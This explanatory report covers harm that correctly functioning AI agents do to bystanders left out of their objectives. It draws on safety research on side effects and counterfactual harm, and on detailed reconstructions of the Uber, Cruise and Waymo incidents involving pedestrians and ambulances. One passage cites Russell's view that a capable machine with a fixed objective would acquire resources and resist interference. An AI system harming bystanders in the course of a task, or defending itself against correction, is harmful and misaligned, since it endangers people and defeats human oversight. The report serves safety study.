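# Unintended harm from artificial agents whose goals leave people out

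## How can a machine that does its task correctly endanger people?

Unintended harm from artificial agents is harm that a robot, a driverless car or a piece of software does to people while carrying out its task as its designers meant. Every part works, but the machine injures, blocks or frightens someone because nothing in its goal or its model of the world represents that person. People have worried about this since the first learning machines of the 1950s, and it has become a practical concern as driverless cars and service robots have come to share streets, hospitals and homes with people who did not ask for them.

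In this field, an *agent* is a machine or program that chooses actions to reach a goal. Stuart Russell points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that the term does not imply representing someone, as an estate agent does, and that even a thermostat can count as an agent. The *objective* is the quantity or condition that designers build the agent to achieve, such as a reward to maximise or a destination to reach. Usually, people define the objective and the machine does the rest, which Russell calls the "standard model". A *bystander* is a person whom the agent affects and who is neither its user nor its operator, such as a pedestrian or a patient in a corridor. A *negative side effect* is a harmful result of the agent's actions that is not mentioned in its objective.

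Misuse is a separate problem because a person intends the harm and chooses the victim, as with a weapon. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) discusses agents that alter their surroundings in forbidden ways because someone defined their goals poorly, and treats people who would use agents for cyberattacks and phishing as a further danger. Breakdown is also separate, because the machine fails at its own task. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a coding agent from the company Lovable that wrote a login check that let in the people it should have blocked. Nobody noticed, and the faulty check went out in more than 170 apps. The solution there is to make the program do its job, whereas a cart that knocks over a patient while running its route perfectly has no such bug to fix.

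The line between malfunction and correct operation is less clear than this suggests. A camera whose software has no category for a person lying on the floor is working exactly to specification, unlike a camera that has broken and gone dark.

### From Wiener's warning to the vase

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) gave the classic statement of the worry that a machine can endanger people while doing its task correctly, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. By late 1959, draughts programs had begun to beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener argued that a machine may work so fast that its makers understand what it was doing only after it has finished. In that case, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

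Norbert Wiener's examples are about instructions carried out too literally. A bottle factory that runs for maximum output can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work. The story is closer to this report's subject than the factory is, because the wish harms someone other than the man who made it.

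Wiener's warning applies to machines that people cannot usefully interrupt because the action is too fast and irrevocable. His argument allows for an imperfect purpose if someone can stop the machine in time. But he added that the power to stop a machine is of little use without the information that something is going wrong. Bystanders are often the first to notice a problem, but they seldom have a way to stop the machine.

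More than half a century later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) turned the worry into a research problem. It describes a robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room, with a vase of water in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going round it takes longer and breaking it doesn't lower the score. In this sense, the paper argues, an objective focused on one aspect of the environment implicitly expresses indifference to the rest. The designer should have asked for something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

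Most of the examples in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety," a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, involve objects such as vases, furniture and electrical sockets. One passage extends the problem to people. It describes avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding negative externalities, the harms that an activity does to parties who have no say in it. If everyone likes a side effect, nobody needs to prevent it. Designers really want a machine that takes the interests of everyone around it into account, but Amodei and colleagues thought practical systems of that kind were still a long way off.

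The idea quickly spread to tests of artificial agents. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a small test environment for it, a puzzle like the game Sokoban where an agent can push a box in a way it cannot undo. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares programs that operate a computer and clean up after a mistake. One criterion is "side harms", the new damage an agent does during the repair.

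### Three ways to leave a person out

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2021) describes a driverless car that engineers design carefully and test to make sure it yields to pedestrians and obeys traffic rules. On the road, the car does not slow down for puddles, and it drenches people walking beside them. If the objective is travel time, driving fast through the water is optimal, because slowing down adds seconds and earns no reward.

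The car in this example detects pedestrians, since it yields to them. But its software either doesn't predict where the water will go or assigns no penalty to soaking somebody. Saying that a machine "ignores" people is therefore too vague, because people can be missing from what it detects, what it predicts, or what its objective penalizes.

An agent can leave a person out in three ways. Its model of the world may contain nothing that stands for the person, who is then *not represented*. The model may include the person, but the agent may wrongly forecast what the person will do or what will happen to them, so the person is *not predicted*. A failure of this kind played a part in the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Lastly, the agent may have the person in its model and forecast the harm correctly, but its objective may give that harm no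 weight, so the person is *not valued*.

Amodei and colleagues distinguish between a designer who specified the wrong objective and one who specified the right objective for an agent with poor beliefs, whether from bad training data or from a model too crude to express what matters. Of the three omissions, failing to value a person is an error in the objective, and the other two are faults of belief.

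All three can produce the same behaviour, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cart carries linen across a hospital and takes whichever route has the lower penalty, at 1 point per step. The public corridor takes 20 steps, with a 10% chance that the cart does a patient 100 points of harm. The service corridor takes 26 steps and is harmless. If the cart estimates the chance of harm as p and gives the harm a weight of w, where 1 means in full and 0 means not at all, the public corridor's penalty is 20 + w × p × 100.

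| How the patient figures in the software | Public corridor | Service corridor | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in full | 20 + 0.10 × 100 = 30 | 26 | Service |
| Not represented | 20 | 26 | Public |
| Badly predicted (2% instead of 10%) | 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 22 | 26 | Public |
| Not valued (weight 0) | 20 + 0 × 0.10 × 100 = 20 | 26 | Public |

The cart's choice changes at the weight where the two routes have equal penalties. With the true chance of 10%, the public corridor's penalty is 20 + 10w and the other route's is 26, so they are equal at w = 0.6. Below that weight, the cart goes among the patients. A hospital could therefore count an injury at half its real size and still get the same route as a hospital that left patients out altogether. An error in the forecast can have the same effect. At full weight, 20 + 100p = 26 gives p = 0.06, so any estimate under 6% wrongly sends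 the cart through the public corridor.

Small errors can also combine to change the cart's choice. Suppose the cart estimates the chance of harm at 7% and weighs the harm at 0.8. With either error alone, the public corridor scores 27 or 28 points, and the cart still takes the service corridor, which scores 26. Together, the errors lower the public corridor's score to 25.6, and the cart takes it.

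It is impossible to tell from the cart's route log alone which omission was responsible, but each needs a different repair. If the software does not represent a patient, it needs better sensing or a richer set of categories. If its forecast is bad, it needs better data on how patients move and fall. If its objective gives the patient no weight, the objective has to be changed, and until then the other repairs have no effect. A cart that tracks every patient and correctly estimates the risk at exactly 10% still compares 20 with 26 if the weight is zero.

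Even an agent that gives people's safety full weight can endanger them, because a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh that safety. If the service corridor took 31 steps, a cart that counted the patient in full would compare 30 with 31 and drive among the patients, as its objective required. A *hard constraint*, a limit that the agent may not cross whatever its objective would gain, would keep the cart out of the public corridor however long the other route was, but could leave the linen undelivered if the service corridor were closed. Saisubramanian and colleagues similarly note that some side effects are unavoidable, since every road to the destination may have puddles.

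### Why a better optimiser does not help

Making the machine cleverer would not prevent this harm. The cart's calculation is already exact. With the patient at weight zero, 20 is less than 26, and further computing will not find a better answer. A sloppy route planner might spare the patient by luck if it overlooked the public corridor, which a perfect planner would never do. Amodei and colleagues make the general point that maximising the wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data".

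"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that an agent might badly disrupt its surroundings for a tiny advantage in its task. For example, if the service corridor is shortened to 21 steps, the cart that gives patients no weight will run a 10% risk of injuring someone to save a single step.

Russell goes further in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he expects a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective to take steps in advance to ensure it achieves that objective, by acquiring resources and defending itself against interference. His claim concerns machines far more capable than a linen cart, and the case for worrying about bystanders does not depend on it.

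Learning can help when the problem is a bad forecast. More data can raise the cart's estimate from 2% to above 6%, which changes its route without any change to its objective. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a real case of missing knowledge under a sound objective. Driverless cars in Boston, programmed not to run into obstacles, stopped in front of seagulls that would not move. The cars lacked the knowledge that they could edge forward and startle the birds, and developers later added it. But this remedy works only if the data include the harm. A cart whose logs record journey times but not falls will learn nothing about falls, even from a million journeys. The data must also show that the recorded event is undesirable. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention a robot that can observe the scratch it has left on a wall but has no information that the scratch is undesirable.

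*Social Impact*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, argues that a machine can go wrong in too many ways for designers to write them all into its objective for each task. A delivery robot should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, though outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. If its only instruction is to be as quick as possible, the optimal plan may include some of these side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain that even diligent designers will miss some harms, because side effects are hard to identify in advance, people use machines in different places from where engineers tested them, and preferences vary between individuals and cultures. Researchers have therefore taken an interest in *impact penalties*, general terms in the objective that lower the agent's score for changing its surroundings at all, compared with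 a baseline such as what would have happened had it done nothing. With these penalties, designers do not have to list the harmful changes.

A sceptic can reply that these harms come from ordinary carelessness, and that each designer should simply get the objective right. Amodei and colleagues consider this view but prefer a general method, because the same side effects recur across very different tasks. For example, neither a cleaning robot nor a painting robot should knock over furniture. Amodei and colleagues also say that no general method would replace testing or careful thought about how a particular system might fail. The sceptic has a point about the hospital cart, since its designers could have foreseen that it would meet patients. The case for a general method is stronger for machines that go anywhere, because their designers cannot know beforehand whom the machines will meet.

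### Harm as a comparison

In the cart example, harm was a number with no explanation of where it came from. A designer who wants a machine to avoid harming people has to decide what counts as harming them. Counting bad outcomes is not enough, because some of them, such as falls in a corridor, can happen without the machine.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what they describe as the most widely accepted definition in philosophy, the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. To make this computable they compare what happened with what would have happened under some *default action*, which may be doing nothing, giving a placebo or following standard practice. In simplified notation the harm of an action is

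harm = Σ P(y\*) × max{0, U(default, y\*) − U(action, y)}

Here y is the outcome that occurred, y\* is an outcome that might have occurred under the default action, P(y\*) is its probability given everything that happened, and U measures how well off the person is. The "max" excludes cases where the person would have been no better off under the default action. Those cases count as benefit, which has a mirror-image formula.

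In their leading example, half the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. An agent that looks only at outcome statistics cannot tell the treatments apart. Doctors can, and they prefer treatment 1 because it kills nobody who would have lived without it. Of the 20% whom treatment 2 kills, half would have recovered untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. Both treatments raise survival by 30 percentage points over no treatment, which equals benefit minus harm (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2).

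This matters for bystanders because casualty totals also offset harm to one person against benefit to another. A driverless car might spare one pedestrian whom a human driver would have hit, and hit another whom a human driver would have missed. The total number of casualties would be the same. By this definition, with the human driver as the default, the car would have harmed the second pedestrian, and the benefit to the first would not cancel that harm. Richens and colleagues call the affected person "the user" and write U for that person's preferences, but the formula applies equally well to someone who never used the machine.

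An agent can take this measure of harm into account by maximising U − λ × harm, where U is utility and λ, called "harm aversion", is the extra benefit needed to justify each unit of harm. In a dose-response model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, taken from a meta-analysis of trials, the best dose falls from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day when λ is 100. Doses slightly below the standard optimum can cut expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment's effect by 2%.

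An agent can cause harm even when it is designed to be cautious. In one example, Alice has invested $80, with an expected return of $100, though the actual return could be much higher or lower. Her software assistant can multiply the stake by anything from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return the $80. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade that adds $10, however the designer tunes it. If it is cautious enough, it shrinks or cancels the investment instead, because its objective does not distinguish losses it causes from losses the market would have caused anyway.

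Richens and colleagues then prove that the problem is general. A *factual* objective scores only the action, the circumstances and the outcome, so it can be evaluated from data alone. Standard machine-learning objectives are of this kind, including those learned from human feedback. An action is *strictly harmful* if some alternative offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. An agent that maximises U − λ × harm, where U is utility and λ is above zero, never takes such an action in any environment, because the alternative would always score higher. But for any factual objective, there is some change in how actions lead to outcomes that makes the agent's best policy strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains from scratch after the change. The theorem requires a default action and two others, and the best result of each action must be better than the worst result of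 any other.

The two treatments illustrate why. A designer could add a penalty for deaths after treatment 2, and the agent would behave well. But if the world changed so that treatment 1 became the one that kills patients who would have lived, the penalty would be on the wrong treatment, even though the survival rates might look the same as before.

The theorem is strong, but narrower than the abstract's claim that such algorithms are "guaranteed to pursue harmful policies following distributional shifts". Richens and colleagues prove that at least one damaging shift exists for each objective, but not that it is likely or that the harm would be great. Their remedy requires the agent to have a causal model of its surroundings that can answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and the proofs assume no hidden common causes. Few designers have such a model for a crowded corridor,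 though Richens and colleagues say it is still possible to put an upper bound on the harm when the model is unknown.

Whether an action counts as harm still depends heavily on the default it is compared with. According to the appendices of *Counterfactual harm*, a doctor who fails to give the treatment that guidelines require has harmed the patient, because the default is to treat, while a passer-by with no duty of care who does the same has only failed to help. The natural default for the hospital cart is to stay parked, so a collision with a patient is harm. If the default were instead a porter who pushes the linen down the same corridor and causes the same accidents, the harm would be zero.

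Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of well-being rather than a default action. An event harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level. They have in mind cases where one cause preempts another, such as a military drone bombing a refugee camp that a rebel group was about to destroy. The refugees would have died anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the bombing shows no harm, which seems absurd. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by holding the other party's conduct fixed in the comparison. They concede, though, that some cases with exactly the same causal structure call for the opposite treatment, so the analyst must also choose which treatment to use. They also think the definition based on default well-being attributes harm too readily. Under that definition, an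 officer who does not swim out to a drowning soldier harms him, even when enemy sharpshooters would have killed the soldier whatever the officer did.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* gives the example of a driverless car that comes upon a stationary vehicle on a highway, 8 seconds from impact. Its rules give Bob, the man at the wheel, 10 seconds to take over. There isn't enough time for that, so the car steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, Bob and the other driver would both have suffered much worse injuries. Bob claims that with a warning he could have swerved around the vehicle unhurt. Whether the car harmed him depends on the default action its choice is compared with. It harmed him if the default is to warn him and he is right about his driving, but not if the default is to do nothing. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* treats this room for disagreement about defaults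 as an advantage of its definition, and *Counterfactual harm* leaves the choice of default to whoever is asking the question.

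## What happened when self-driving cars hit pedestrians?

Self-driving cars keep better records than the hospital cart, whose route log could not show why it went among the patients. The car's computers store the sensor data, how the software classified each object and where it predicted the object would go. After a crash, investigators can use these records to work out whether a person was missing from the car's model of the world, its forecasts or its objective. They have done this in detail for collisions in Tempe in 2018 and San Francisco in 2023.

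### Tempe, March 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road with no crosswalk nearby. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives the fullest account in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

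The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The system tracked something at her position from then until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian. Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, produced most of the classifications.

| Seconds before impact | What the software took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
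| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | "Other" (unknown object) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and "other" by turns | Along the next lane and nowhere by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | "Other" | Nowhere, but partly in the Volvo's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the Volvo's lane, in its path |

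Two design choices led to these forecasts. The software predicted an object's path from its recent positions and from a "goal", meaning what objects of that class usually do in that place. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was generally to move along the lane. But whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new object, and usually as a stationary one. When a classification lasted long enough for the software to record a new series of positions, it predicted that she would travel along the lane beside the Volvo, although she was walking across it. Objects classified as "other" had no goal, and the software ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

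Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians no goal of crossing unless they were near a crosswalk. It could still have projected a person's path from her observed speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

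People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators reported occasionally meeting people who crossed between junctions, and the company trained its operators to expect this. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed a risk it should have anticipated.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the unknown object. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible and a collision was imminent, but the car did not brake. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for nothing, so they had built in a one-second delay called "action suppression". During that second, the software rechecked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert her when the delay began.

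The delay applied whenever avoiding a crash required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than a set limit. After the one-second delay, the car would brake as hard as its settings allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, without braking hard to reduce the speed of impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

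A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that removing the one-second delay alone would have done little for the woman. Full braking at 0.71 g, starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph, but the system's limit on how quickly braking could build up would have kept it at about 35 mph. Uber later removed the delay and raised the build-up limit to four times its old value.

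The Volvo had factory-fitted emergency braking that could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to prioritise commands from two systems. Volvo's simulations suggested that the factory system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A British testing organisation, Thatcham Research, recreated the scene on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the standard car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

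The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She was streaming a television show and looked down from about 6 seconds before the crash until about 1 second before it. An attentive driver would have had between 2 and 4 seconds to notice the woman and respond in time. The NTSB listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to deal with their complacency as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk in front of an approaching car. Her blood contained a level of methamphetamine that strongly indicated impairment.

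The NTSB looked beyond the operator's inattention. Its report cites research consistently finding that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems for failures, and that they get worse as failures become rarer. Uber had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one about five months before the crash. Because the software had no model of people crossing mid-road, their safety depended on somebody in the car paying attention.

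Of the three omissions, the Tempe crash mainly shows a person *not predicted*. Ordinary perception failure is part of the explanation, since the sensors and classifier never identified her consistently. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* attributes the failure to classify her to the lack of a crosswalk, while its final report treats classification as a difficult problem for any such system. Even with the same unreliable classifier, the system could have detected an object moving steadily across the road if it had kept her earlier positions. The rule against braking merely to soften a crash also comes close to leaving her *not valued*, because that part of the software treated a collision at 39 mph the same as one at 20 mph, although the faster one is much more dangerous to a pedestrian.

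Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's history when it reclassified the object and could predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. The company then replayed the sensor data from the crash through a later version. It reported that this version correctly identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and because the later version included other changes, the result does not show which repair would have saved her.

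### San Francisco, October 2023

The second case involved an empty driverless taxi operated in San Francisco by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, the taxi was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars entered the junction. A woman was walking over the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then started moving again with her underneath.

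Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on the reports for a more critical account, *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's recognised the woman as a pedestrian early on, and it tracked her for more than half a minute before the collision. When she stepped into the car's lane, the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the car arrived. The car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph over the 2.6 seconds she spent in the lane. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down, or take other action as necessary, for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Relying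 on a confident forecast leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens.

About 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit the woman, its software predicted paths for her and for the Nissan in the next lane that were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the software checked whether either path would conflict with the car's own route, but not whether the Nissan might hit the woman. It treated her as a possible obstacle, so the danger she was in did not affect the car's plan as long as she was clear of its path.

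The Nissan hit the pedestrian at 21.7 mph, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Within about a second, Cruise's software was losing track of her. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before the second impact. The car didn't start to brake until 0.25 seconds before hitting her, when it detected something in the road ahead. It had slowed from 19.1 mph to 18.6 mph when it hit her.

Cruise said publicly that its car "unavoidably struck her". Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well. A person typically needs 2 to 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, and braking from that speed takes another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds. Even the quickest driver in that range would have needed 3.1 seconds from the first collision, but would have had only 2.9 seconds.

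A computer can respond in less than 2 seconds, however. Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact, and the Nissan had hit the woman 2.1 seconds before that point. Exponent still concluded that the second collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the first. Large parts of its analysis are blacked out in the public version, and the reason for this conclusion is not clear from the visible figures. Koopman argues that the car had enough time. He also objects to comparing it with a human driver's reflexes when the industry promotes driverless cars for their faster reactions and better sensors. His argument is persuasive for a car that had treated the first collision as a warning, but weaker for one that waited until the woman was in its lane, because it would have had to respond instantly.

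At the moment of impact, the car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, leaving only a raised leg in view. The collision software relied on its last tracking data, which was wrong, and placed her at the side of the car. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was after a frontal collision, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, it did not count the spot as an acceptable place to stop. It came to rest 1.78 seconds after impact and moved off again about a twentieth of a second later.

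The car dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement and a wheel began to spin, and the software registered the resulting discrepancy in wheel speeds as a fault in the car's own motion. Without that fault, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

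Such a manoeuvre is meant to bring the car to what engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman notes that the term overstates the safety of this condition, which is only a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. In this case, the attempt to reach it hurt someone. Pulling over makes sense if the main danger is a stationary car blocking traffic. Cruise had been heavily criticised for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have influenced the design. He recommends that after a collision a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be underneath it. Cruise's remote staff connected within 5 seconds, but the car was already moving. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

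What happened after the impact is the clearest case in the record of a person *not represented*, because the woman was under the car and its model of the world had nobody there. It is harder to argue that the software did not value her. It treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible person when selecting its response to a collision, and the car would have stayed put if the software had located the impact correctly. Before the impact, she was also *not predicted*, because the software never modeled what the Nissan might do to her.

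Perception failure mostly explains the dragging. Exponent named the false side-impact reading as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor, and it found no hardware failures or software faults. But perception failure does not explain why an uncertain car was allowed to start moving again almost immediately. Exponent remarked that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something, and would not have driven on without finding out what it was. That driver might be just as unable to see under the car, but would know that a person had been there a moment earlier.

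Cruise's repair supports this reading. According to the *ODI Resume* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said that with the update the car "would have remained stationary" on 2 October. The agency's summary says that after a collision the car could pull over when it should have stayed still, including when it had hit a pedestrian low on the ground.

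Cruise suffered more for failing to tell regulators about the dragging than for the incident itself. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but the staff at those first meetings did not point it out. They played or tried to play a full video, often over a poor internet connection, and relied on it to show the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. By the time NHTSA closed its inquiry in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operating.

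### Santa Monica, January 2026

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV, and so was in view of the sensors for less time than the people in the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, who were in view for several seconds. The child's injuries were minor. Waymo said that its car detected the child emerging from behind the SUV and braked hard, slowing from about 17 mph to under 6 mph at contact. It added that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

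That difference matters because an impact at 14 mph carries more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph. But the comparison puts the hypothetical human driver at the same place and speed as the car, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have been going 17 mph past double-parked cars while children were arriving at school.

Waymo's figures suggest that a human driving at about 12 mph, 5 mph slower than Waymo's car, could have stopped in time despite slower reactions. Braking distance grows with the square of speed. Waymo's car slowed from 17 to 6 mph before impact, which takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of braking distance. The human in the model slowed from 17 to 14 mph, which takes 17² − 14² = 93. If both brake equally hard, the human's slower reaction uses up the other 160 units, or about 9.4 for each mph of speed. A human travelling at speed v would then stop in time if v² +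 9.4v is no more than 253, which gives about 12 mph. Waymo's car, with its quicker reaction, would have stopped just short from about 16 mph. These estimates are rough because the published speeds are rounded and a slower car would have reached the spot later.

NHTSA opened an investigation that focused on whether the car had been driving cautiously enough given how close it was to the school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians nearby. This is a better question than whether the car braked quickly enough, because quick braking cannot make up for a speed that leaves too little room to stop.

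No sensor on the car could see through the SUV, so ordinary perception failure does not explain this collision. If the software left the person out, it did so by failing to predict someone it could not yet detect, a problem that did not arise in Tempe. A driver near a school can expect that a child may run out even when none is in sight. Waymo's published speeds do not show whether its software made such an allowance. It may have slowed the car somewhat for this reason, or it may have treated the lane as empty.

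### Do driverless cars injure fewer people overall?

Three collisions cannot show whether driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers, so researchers compare injury rates per mile. In the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025) studied Waymo's driving without a human at the wheel up to January 2025. They compared the crashes that Waymo had to report to the federal government with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, based mostly on police records. The researchers adjusted the human injury figures upwards because people do not report every crash to the police. They counted crashes regardless of who was at fault.

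Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries.

Kusano and his colleagues worked for Waymo, and the upward adjustment favours their employer. However, the reduction for pedestrians would still be 84% if the true human rate were half their estimate. The benchmark is a more serious limitation. Average human driving includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and many old cars without automatic braking. Beating that average is worthwhile, since those are the drivers on the road, but it does not show that a Waymo car is safer than an attentive person in a modern car.

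The mileage is also too small to reveal much about deaths. Road crashes in the United States kill roughly 1.3 people for every 100 million miles driven, so average driving would lead to less than one death over 56.7 million miles.

One company's safety record also doesn't show whether another company's cars are safe. Quinn Emanuel's report repeated a Cruise statement that the October crash was the first time its cars had injured a pedestrian in over five million miles of driving. NHTSA later counted five collisions between Cruise vehicles and pedestrians, three of which involved injuries. NHTSA gave no dates for the collisions, so the two counts may cover different periods or kinds of driving.

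The injury rate matters most for deciding whether to let these cars on the road, but it does not show what the software leaves out. Even if fewer people are hurt overall, they may include people a human driver would have avoided hitting, as in the earlier example of the two pedestrians. A gap in the software can also go unnoticed until it puts someone in danger. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit Uber's car. In two others, Uber's cars hit a bent bollard and a parked car.

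## Why do driverless cars block ambulances and pass stopped school buses?

Crash counts leave out the harm a car can do without hitting anything. A driverless car that blocks an ambulance endangers a patient who may be several streets away, beyond the range of its sensors. A car that drives past a school bus while children are getting off puts them at risk even if it hits none of them. The software may have labelled every nearby object correctly, but it does not recognize what the people are doing together or what other road users must do in response, such as following an officer's hand signals instead of the traffic light or waiting until the children have crossed.

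### The Austin shooting

At about 2 a.m. on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others at a bar on West Sixth Street in Austin, Texas. A Waymo car was on its way to collect a rider nearby, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026). About eight minutes after the first emergency call, the car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street, blocking an ambulance, which had to take another route. An ambulance commander described this to city council members at an April meeting, The Austin Chronicle reported. A police officer got into the car and moved it within two minutes of arriving, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

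In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*, Waymo said that the car had detected a road blockage and begun a U-turn, and that it "briefly yielded" when an ambulance appeared halfway through the turn. If that is right, the software recognised the ambulance and applied a sensible rule, to stop for ambulances. But drivers should pull over to the side first so that the ambulance can pass, and a car that stops halfway through a U-turn is still in the way.

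Robert Luckritz, the ambulance service's chief, said of the delay in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that crews had reached the scene within 57 seconds and that "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes". That is credible, since other crews were already there, but it also means the delay was harmless partly because those crews happened to be close.

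Luckritz was speaking the day after the shooting, about the blockage in a widely shared video. At the April meeting, a fire battalion chief described a different blockage. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars were stopped at a junction beside it, and ambulances were backing up behind them. Firefighters and police tried for several minutes to wave the cars on, while the traffic light went through several cycles. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. City officials' assurance about patient care was about the blockage on Nueces Street, so it doesn't show whether this one delayed anyone's treatment.

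A police lieutenant told the same meeting that driverless cars had struggled with human traffic control since July 2023 and complied with traffic signals more than with the officers directing them. Software can detect an officer as a pedestrian without recognizing that the officer's raised hand overrides a green light. Similarly, a flat fire hose is only a bump in the road to an ordinary car, but firefighters are about to need it for water. In October 2025, a Waymo car entered a fire scene, backed over a hose and got stuck when the hose filled with water.

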